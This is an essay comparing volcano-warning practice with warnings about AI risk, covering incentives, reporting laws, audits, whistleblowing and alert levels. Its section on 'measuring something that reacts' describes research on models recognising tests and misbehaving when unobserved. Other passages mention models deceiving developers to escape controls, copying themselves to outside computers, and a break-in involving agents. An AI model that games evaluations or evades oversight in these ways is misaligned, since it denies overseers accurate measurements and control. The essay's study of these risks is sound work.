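In a simple model of how blame affects a scientist's advice, the scientist faces a penalty F for a false alarm, such as criticism or a lost job, and a penalty M for a missed disaster. If p is the chance of disaster, the expected penalty is p × M for staying silent and (1 − p) × F for warning. Warning is the safer choice for the scientist when p is greater than F/(F + M).

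If false alarms and missed disasters carry equal penalties, a self-interested scientist warns only when the probability of disaster is above 50%. If the penalty for a missed disaster is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10%, which is also Marzocchi and Woo's figure for evacuating the area around Vesuvius. Some blame for missed disasters therefore pushes scientists towards the right threshold. But if a missed disaster means prison, and that is 999 times worse for the scientist than the penalty for a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%, and the public will hear warnings almost constantly.

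There was some sign of this in Italy in January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, when a moderate earthquake struck the Garfagnana area of Tuscany. Officials passed on a warning that more shaking was possible, and thousands of people spent a night away from their homes, but no large earthquake followed. This is a single case, and the warning may have been reasonable. The model also leaves out the option of not advising at all. The physicist Luciano Maiani, then head of the major risks commission, resigned in protest the day after the verdict.

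In the United States, the legal status of volcano alerts seems to delay them. Fearnley and Beaven found that users thought the observatories held back alerts until they were more certain, because a raised level counts as a formal warning under federal law. Scientists got round this by telephoning people, since a call was not an official warning. This helped the people they called, but everyone else had to wait for the official alert.

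Liability seems most useful when it applies to what people knew and failed to pass on. GNS could fix its fault easily, and said in 2024 that it was carrying out the recommendations of an independent review. Punishing an honest forecast that turns out wrong gives scientists a reason to hedge or say nothing. Courts can tell an honest error from a failure to share information more easily if the team recorded its evidence, disagreements and reasons at the time. GNS's missing records counted against it, although the judge gave it some credit for the conversations.

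### Developers that assess their own models

AI companies combine roles that were separate on Whakaari, where tour companies sold visits but did not monitor the volcano or set its alert level. An AI developer tests its own model, decides how dangerous it is and sells access to it.

The conflict of interest can distort warnings in either direction. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to understate the danger. It may also gain by overstating the danger, either as advertising or because costly safety rules may hurt smaller rivals more. Outsiders cannot tell how often either happens, because they see mainly what the company publishes. Developers have published unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, described its own model's conduct in one test as severe dishonesty. The UK AI Security Institute had run that test and also reported it, so readers could compare two accounts.

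The guidelines' rule about personal precautions would apply well to AI developers. A company that keeps a model off the internet, or limits which staff can use it, has already judged the model dangerous enough to protect itself from. It should tell officials about the precaution and the reason for it. OpenAI made such a disclosure voluntarily in August 2026, when it announced that it had paused some internal work with Astra.

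California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

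SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it probably would not have qualified.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can sign its code of practice to show that they comply. Besides the two-day limit for critical infrastructure, the code sets limits of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights, and ten days for reporting a death. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The five-day limit arguably covers the Hugging Face case, but the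 days before OpenAI recognised its own agents would not have counted.

California will publish only anonymised summaries of the reports it receives. This protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but it means hospitals must rely on officials to pass on a warning.

### Auditors and insiders

An outside auditor could check whether a developer's account of its own model is accurate. On 29 September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to measure the companies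 against.

The Whakaari case is a reason to be cautious about audits. According to RNZ, the island's management company argued that WorkSafe had approved audits of White Island Tours before and after an eruption in 2016. The tour company passed and kept running tours. An audit can confirm that a company follows its procedures without assessing whether the activity is acceptable. Auditors also have a reason not to upset a developer that chooses and pays them. The accord's audits would be more useful if auditors could see unpublished test results and had to report serious findings to the government as well as to the company.

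Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. In 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares unless they promised not to criticise the company, which then dropped the practice. Soon afterwards 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking AI companies for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation.

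SB 53 protects AI company staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update anyone who uses it on their report. But an engineer on another team who happens to notice a problem may not be covered, and the law does not specifically protect going to a journalist.

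### When a joint warning looks like collusion

Unlike volcano observatories, which can agree on a message without objection, AI companies compete for customers, and agreements between competitors can break the law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

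The subscribers' worry is legitimate in principle, because companies that agree to hold back better products could keep prices up while claiming to protect the public. But when companies jointly warn the public about what they have found in tests, customers gain information and lose nothing. An agreement to delay a product does deprive customers of something, and a court may want to know whether the danger justified it. A lawsuit that treats a joint warning as evidence of such an agreement could make executives more guarded about both.

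The government could set the limit or run the discussion itself, so that the companies follow a public rule instead of a private deal. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition-law experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would at least know before an emergency which safety information they can exchange.

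### A body that assembles weak signals

The former head of CISA proposed in Oman Observer a weekly council where this exchange could take place. She compares the AI incidents of 2026 with the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American agencies each held part of the evidence and nobody put it together. The council would examine incidents, near misses and new abilities across companies, including intelligence about foreign developers.

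Each week it would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals and ask what the government should do now if that explanation were true. It would write a classified assessment covering the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps to take. One White House official could then order more tests, convene an emergency response or alert the president. She thinks this needs no new law or agency, because CISA has already persuaded fierce competitors to share information about cyberattacks.

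The proposal would fix a weakness, since each developer sees only its own incidents. But starting from the most dangerous plausible story makes it hard for officials to see that story in proportion, a problem the volcanologists recognised in 1999. They advise teams never to ignore the worst case, and to estimate its probability alongside those of milder outcomes. A council that produced a frightening story every week without probabilities would soon lose credibility, as an alert level does when it never comes down.

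The council's membership is also a difficulty, because the companies would supply the evidence about their own products and help to interpret it. A volcano observatory has staff who can read the instruments without asking anyone's permission. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government institute with its own testers, legal access to unreleased models and the power to publish. The council could rely on such an institute for its evidence, as a civil-protection committee relies on an observatory. Since the assessment would be classified, someone would also need to be responsible for turning it into a warning for the hospitals and power companies that have to act.

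### Whether AI warnings could have one voice

The 1999 procedure assumes a team that shares its data and can agree to support a combined estimate. AI experts meet neither condition, because the data belong to competing companies and the experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too far apart for a combined figure to mean much.

Speaking with one voice is realistic and useful during a specific incident. If a model escapes its developer's control, people need one source to tell them which model it is, what it is attacking and what to switch off. These are mostly questions of fact, and a government institute could answer them even if its staff disagreed completely about the risk of human extinction. The institute would need a written plan and a named spokesperson before the incident.

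The guidelines' fallback, in which a neutral person explains the competing views and what evidence could decide between them, suits the larger question better. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, does something similar by setting out where experts agree and disagree. It appears too rarely to serve as a crisis warning, but governments could ask the same people to comment quickly when something serious happens.

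A single official voice would also be easy for a government to control. At L'Aquila the government wanted to keep people calm, and residents heard a reassuring message. In September 2026 the American president was calling fears about AI a hoax, and an official spokesperson who reported to him might have found it hard to contradict him. Outside scientists, foreign institutes and former employees are a useful check on this kind of pressure, even though they make the overall message less consistent.

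The guidelines advise visiting scientists to leave public statements to the local team. Applying that to AI would silence much of this outside criticism, but the guidelines' procedure for dissent is worth copying. An Anthropic or OpenAI researcher who thought the company's risk report was wrong could ask for a dissenting note in the same document. If the company refused, the researcher would have to decide whether to go public, as a visiting volcanologist would. Going public would carry less legal protection than reporting the danger to the state.

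## Where the comparison between volcanoes and AI fails

The 1999 guidelines assume that scientists are watching something that nobody made or can influence. People build AI, and the companies and governments warned about it can change what happens next. Six such differences limit how far volcanic practice applies to AI. Some matter little because volcanologists face a milder version of the same problem, but others remove the reason a practice works.

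### No past catastrophes to count

Volcanologists have records of thousands of eruptions, in archives and in rock deposits. No AI catastrophe of the kind people fear has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases or check whether the people forecasting it have any skill.

The years so far without an AI catastrophe are a poor substitute for a volcano's eruption record, because they are almost no evidence against a catastrophe later this century. No such record can help estimate the risk of extinction, because anyone alive to examine it will find that extinction has not happened, however great the danger was.

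Future incidents may be hard to count too. Mengesha points out that harms from AI often lack clear boundaries. A cyberattack might spread into a biosafety failure, or a model might copy part of itself to outside computers and leave its developer unsure how serious this is. People would disagree about whether either was the event they had warned of.

Volcanologists have also had to issue warnings without a good record of the volcano's past activity, as at Pinatubo, and they relied on what they knew about similar volcanoes. AI analysts can likewise draw on the long record of cyberattacks and laboratory accidents. That record helps much more with misuse than with loss of control, which has no close analogue.

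### Measuring something that reacts

An observatory can publish its warning criteria without affecting the magma, but if an AI developer publishes a test, the test may end up in the next model's training data. Even if it doesn't, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 AI models can tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

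Some of the cues were unrelated to testing. All the models tended to rate conversations with Anthropic's Claude as more like real use, and the identity of the model in the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The researchers partly corrected for this. Their experiment also shows only that models can recognise tests when asked, not that they consider whether they are being tested unprompted or behave differently as a result.

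Other work suggests that models do behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed one model's tendency to mention that it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. Models rarely made such remarks in the paper's own tests, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

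A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly distort measurements of its behaviour. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. If they know the 80% figure, they can divide 2% by the remaining 20% to recover the true rate. But if the model actually recognises 90% of tests, the same 2% would mean a true rate of 20%. The correction also assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical. Recognition can also make the measured rate too high, because a model may behave worse if it recognises that a simulation has no consequences.

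Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and cut emissions while it lasted. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring exhaust on the road, and road tests are now compulsory in Europe. AI developers can likewise monitor real use, build tests from it, and discard the tests that models recognise most easily, which is one purpose of Li and colleagues' benchmark. They can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate tests from real use in each of six models. Like road tests, though, monitoring finds faults only after release, which is acceptable for exhaust fumes but not for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

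Governments react to warnings too. At Pinatubo, telling people early how bad an eruption would be could only help them prepare. But if someone announces that a model can break into well-defended computers, every government also learns that such models are worth having. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that grades possible AI incidents by whether they would lead to restraint, predicts that most military incidents would not, for this reason. An estimated 80,000 American personnel already use a targeting system called Maven, and commanders who see it speed up their work tend to want more of it. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. In that world, a public warning about a rival's model might provoke an attack on it.

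Developers can reduce this risk by first warning those who can fix the problem, as security researchers do when they tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. People's reactions also give AI warnings their one great advantage over volcano warnings, which cannot stop an eruption. An AI warning can persuade a company not to release a model.

### No safe distance

Evacuation works because a volcano stays where it is. A family near Pinatubo could protect itself by leaving, whatever the neighbours did. No one could move away from an engineered disease or from an AI system that had spread across the world's computers. Protection would have to come from restraining the source, and a country that restrained only its own developers would still be exposed to the risks created by developers elsewhere.

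Barnett and Scher argue that restraint would require governments to know where the specialised chips are and what people are using them for, and to prevent the theft of model weights and training methods. They rate an international halt as having a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, and a moderate risk of locking in a bad regime. They concede that it would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. These ratings are their own judgement, and people who think catastrophe unlikely would give more weight to the delay. Their case for building the ability to halt is easier to accept, since a government may want that option without having decided to use it. Mammoth Lakes got its second road out of town for much the same reason.

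In a few cases, people have made a volcano itself less dangerous. In 1919 Kelud, a volcano in Java, erupted through its crater lake, and the resulting lahars killed about 5,000 people. Dutch engineers then dug tunnels that drained most of the lake, and the next big eruption, in 1951, killed only a handful. But that eruption damaged the tunnels, the lake refilled, and more than 200 people died when Kelud erupted in 1966. The tunnels worked only as long as someone maintained them, and a halt on AI would have to be maintained for much longer and in many countries at once.

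People can still get out of reach of smaller AI hazards, much as they can by moving away from a volcano. For example, a hospital that can run offline can stay out of reach of a cyberattack, whoever launches it.

### The people who know most have a stake

AI developers build models and sell access to them, whereas volcanologists have no such commercial interest in volcanoes. This conflict of interest makes it harder to rely on a single expert voice. Excluding developers would not solve the problem, because their staff know the models best.

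Hiding conflicts of interest makes things worse. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) kept the names of its emergency committee secret to shield the members from commercial and political pressure. CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, which reports the views of the physician who led a review of the response, says the secrecy instead fed suspicion about the members' outside links. An AI body that relies on company staff would do better to publish their names and what they own.

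Nuclear power is also an industry that supplies much of the evidence about its own dangers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes scholars drawing on nuclear liability law, which typically makes the plant operator responsible for an accident, limits how much it owes and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A company insuring an AI developer would have a financial reason to check the developer's account of a model. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none from AI catastrophes. A limit on liability would also leave the public to bear the losses above it in the worst cases.

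### Alerts that may never end

Most volcanic alerts cover one mountain and end when the unrest does. A waiting period like PHIVOLCS's therefore suits a volcano, but not an AI model that keeps its abilities. The danger may also spread, because other developers often match a model's abilities within months.

Epidemiologists have more experience with hazards that persist. As *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* notes, WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, although the virus was still circulating and the risk of another pandemic remained high. By then most people were less vulnerable to the virus because they had some immunity from vaccines or infection.

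Singapore's colour-coded COVID-19 alert scale rated the disease itself and took no account of vaccines or whether hospitals could cope. As a result, it stayed at orange for more than two years, according to officials who had worked on it (Rohan, Bochner and colleagues, *COVID-19 alert level systems*, 2026). Officials were also reluctant to raise it to red for fear of alarming people.

An alert about AI and cyberattacks could end the way the COVID-19 emergency did. A government institute could test the model's attacks on a sample of hospitals every few months and lower the alert once they rarely succeeded. An alert about loss of control would be harder to end, because nobody knows what the equivalent of immunity would be. Barnett and Scher would keep a halt in place until there was "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades.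 There is no agreed test for that confidence, and governments may refuse to start a halt if they can't see how it would end. A halt that expired unless governments renewed it would be easier to accept, but it could lapse because people were tired of it, as the alert at Agung partly did.

### Success that leaves no evidence

Pinatubo would have erupted whether or not people left, and the buried villages showed doubters that the warning had been right. If a warning leads companies to restrain an AI model and so prevents a catastrophe, no event will confirm it. The warnings that prompted the year-2000 software repairs had the same problem. Observatories earn trust partly through public forecasts that came true, and AI forecasters whose warnings succeed may never build such a record.

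If people restrained AI development and no catastrophe followed, they would learn little about whether the warnings had been right. Someone might think that the worried forecasters' 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics' 0.12% are equally likely to be correct. If restraint cut either risk by nine-tenths and the century passed without a catastrophe, their confidence in the worried forecasters should fall from 50% to 49.5%. Without restraint, a century with no catastrophe would lower it to 44%. The sceptics could still argue that the restraint was a waste, and nobody could prove them wrong.

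An eruption is easy to trace to its volcano, but people might not be able to tell whether AI contributed to a disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that the origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, and that showing an AI model had helped to make a virus would be even harder. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer not to look for them. Cyberattacks are usually easier to trace, but when one disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, AI's role was unclear, according to the same essay.

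Some volcanic warnings also go unconfirmed. Scientists still disagree about whether magma rose under Guadeloupe in 1976. At Santorini, it took months of research to show that magma had caused the earthquakes, and researchers could do this because the instruments had kept recording. AI developers could make a similar inquiry possible by keeping their test records and the unprotected copies of their models. Such an inquiry could show that a danger existed, but not that anyone would have acted on it.

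### Whether a giant eruption narrows the gap

Very large eruptions affect people far away. Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for nearly two years and shifted Asia's monsoons, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Volcanoes are part of the forecast*. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, was much larger, and harvests failed in Europe and North America the following year. In 2022 Lara Mani and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy put the chance of another eruption of that size this century at about one in six.

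An eruption like Tambora's would be closer to an AI catastrophe in two ways. Evacuation would not protect people from failed harvests, so governments would have to prepare with food stores, hardier crops and agreements to keep trading. Modern observatories have also never recorded the build-up to such an eruption.

Giant eruptions still differ from an AI catastrophe in other ways. Geologists can date earlier ones from their deposits, which is the basis for the one-in-six estimate. The cooling fades within a few years. The loss would be enormous but limited, so the cost-loss rule would still give a usable answer. Officials have no record of warning the world about such an eruption, because the last one came before there were observatories. Giant eruptions are therefore more useful for learning how to survive a global disaster than how to warn people about one.

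### What happened when alert levels went to pandemics

Volcanologists have seldom taken their lessons to other fields. In a review of the literature on volcanic warnings, Molly Urquhart found that most of the publications (68) had appeared in volcanology journals. Carina Fearnley is an exception. In May 2020, Fearnley and Dixon's *Early Warning Systems for Pandemics* set out what governments could learn from natural hazards as they improvised alert levels for COVID-19. Much of the advice came from Fearnley's research on volcanoes, such as the need for people who set alert levels to talk with those who use them. Fearnley and Dixon also advised that a standard scale has to leave room for local conditions.

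They singled out New Zealand, which already had alert levels for volcanoes, tsunamis and weather. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a four-level COVID-19 scheme on 21 March 2020, with the country at Level 2. New Zealand was at Level 4, a full lockdown, by 25 March and returned to Level 3 on 27 April, according to *Making sense of COVID-19 over time in New Zealand*. Few people died, and *Examining access to and trust in sources of COVID-19 information* reports that life expectancy rose. But New Zealand also closed its borders and traced contacts thoroughly, so these results can't be credited to the alert levels alone. Writing in The Jakarta Post, Fearnley later counted New Zealand, South Africa and South Korea as successes and the United Kingdom and United States as failures, but noted that nobody had compared the schemes systematically.

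Rohan and colleagues came closest, interviewing 18 senior officials from eight places, including New Zealand, South Africa and California. They found that none of the places had formally evaluated its scheme. The officials thought simple levels had helped people understand the risk, but they had helped design or run the levels themselves. They also acknowledged faults. New Zealand briefly tried a Level 2.5, which confused businesses and angered some people. South Africa told people in crowded informal settlements to keep their distance from each other, which they could not do. The United Kingdom's single national level covered both remote parts of Wales and places with far more infections.

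Several officials also distrusted fixed thresholds. One said that COVID-19 was changing so quickly that there was "no very solid ground to build a threshold on". The researchers recommend avoiding fixed thresholds for new diseases, or having people review the result. Japan's weather agency drew the opposite lesson from Ontake and removed its officials' discretion. Both approaches can be right, because Ontake's criteria rested on decades of earthquake counts and the pandemic thresholds did not. AI thresholds are closer to the pandemic ones. However, discretion also allows commercial and political pressure to influence decisions, so a fixed threshold that requires a review and some inexpensive precautions seems safer than relying entirely on thresholds or on discretion.

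At the international level, more warning did not always lead to more action. WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, but *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* reports that most countries did not respond immediately, some because they were protecting their economies and others because they did not understand what the declaration meant. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, note that most countries stepped up their response only after 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no force under its emergency regulations.

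WHO's members then debated adding a milder level below the emergency. They rejected it and instead added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. Zhang and Guo think a milder level would have achieved little, because governments hesitate to spend money early whatever the alert is called. The history of mpox supports this view. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, reports on an independent review that found clear signs in 2023 that the disease was spreading in new ways, but little response until WHO declared a second emergency in August 2024. Helen Clark, a former New Zealand prime minister and one of the review's leaders, said that by the time anyone declares an emergency it is already too late for many people.

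Extra alert levels can also be useless. The scale WHO used for influenza in 2009 had more phases than distinct responses, according to CIDRAP, and it did not measure how severe the illness was. An AI scale would have one of these faults if two of its levels led to the same safeguards, or if it measured how capable models were but not how much harm they could do.

WHO used its new scale in May 2026 for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency, based on eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in Congo and two confirmed cases in Uganda. WHO made the declaration while admitting that it did not know the outbreak's true size. By late August Uganda had gone six weeks without a new case, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*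 (2026) called rapid growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern". Both countries were under the same alert, so local conditions mattered more than the alert level.

### Whether another field fits better

Nuclear safety and pandemic warning each resemble AI on points where volcanoes do not.

| Problem for AI warnings | Nuclear power | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe on record | A few serious accidents to study | Many outbreaks to study |
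| The hazard reacts | Operators react to inspectors, but reactors do not | People change their behaviour, and viruses evolve |
| No safe distance | People can leave, and operators can shut down the reactor | Travel limits only buy time |
| Experts have a stake | Yes, with a separate regulator | Sometimes, as with vaccine makers |
| No clear end | Contamination lasts but mostly stays in one region | The virus may stay, but immunity allows an all-clear |
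| Success is invisible | Mostly | Mostly |

Nuclear power is the better guide to controlling a hazard that companies build and profit from, since a regulator can order a reactor to shut down. Pandemics are the better guide to a hazard that spreads and stays. Neither helps much with the missing record or with models that recognise tests. Mengesha adds that both fields built trust and working relationships over decades, often after disasters, whereas AI governance has to build them before a disaster happens.

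Nuclear practice offers some help with the problem that successful precautions are hard to see. Plants report near misses and failures of individual safety systems, so regulators can see whether the danger is growing even in years without an accident. The *Nuclear Analogy* review finds that researchers are studying these reporting systems, and aviation's, as models for AI. Developers could report each time one safeguard failed and another caught the problem. A falling count would be some evidence that precautions were working, provided companies were still looking for failures just as hard.
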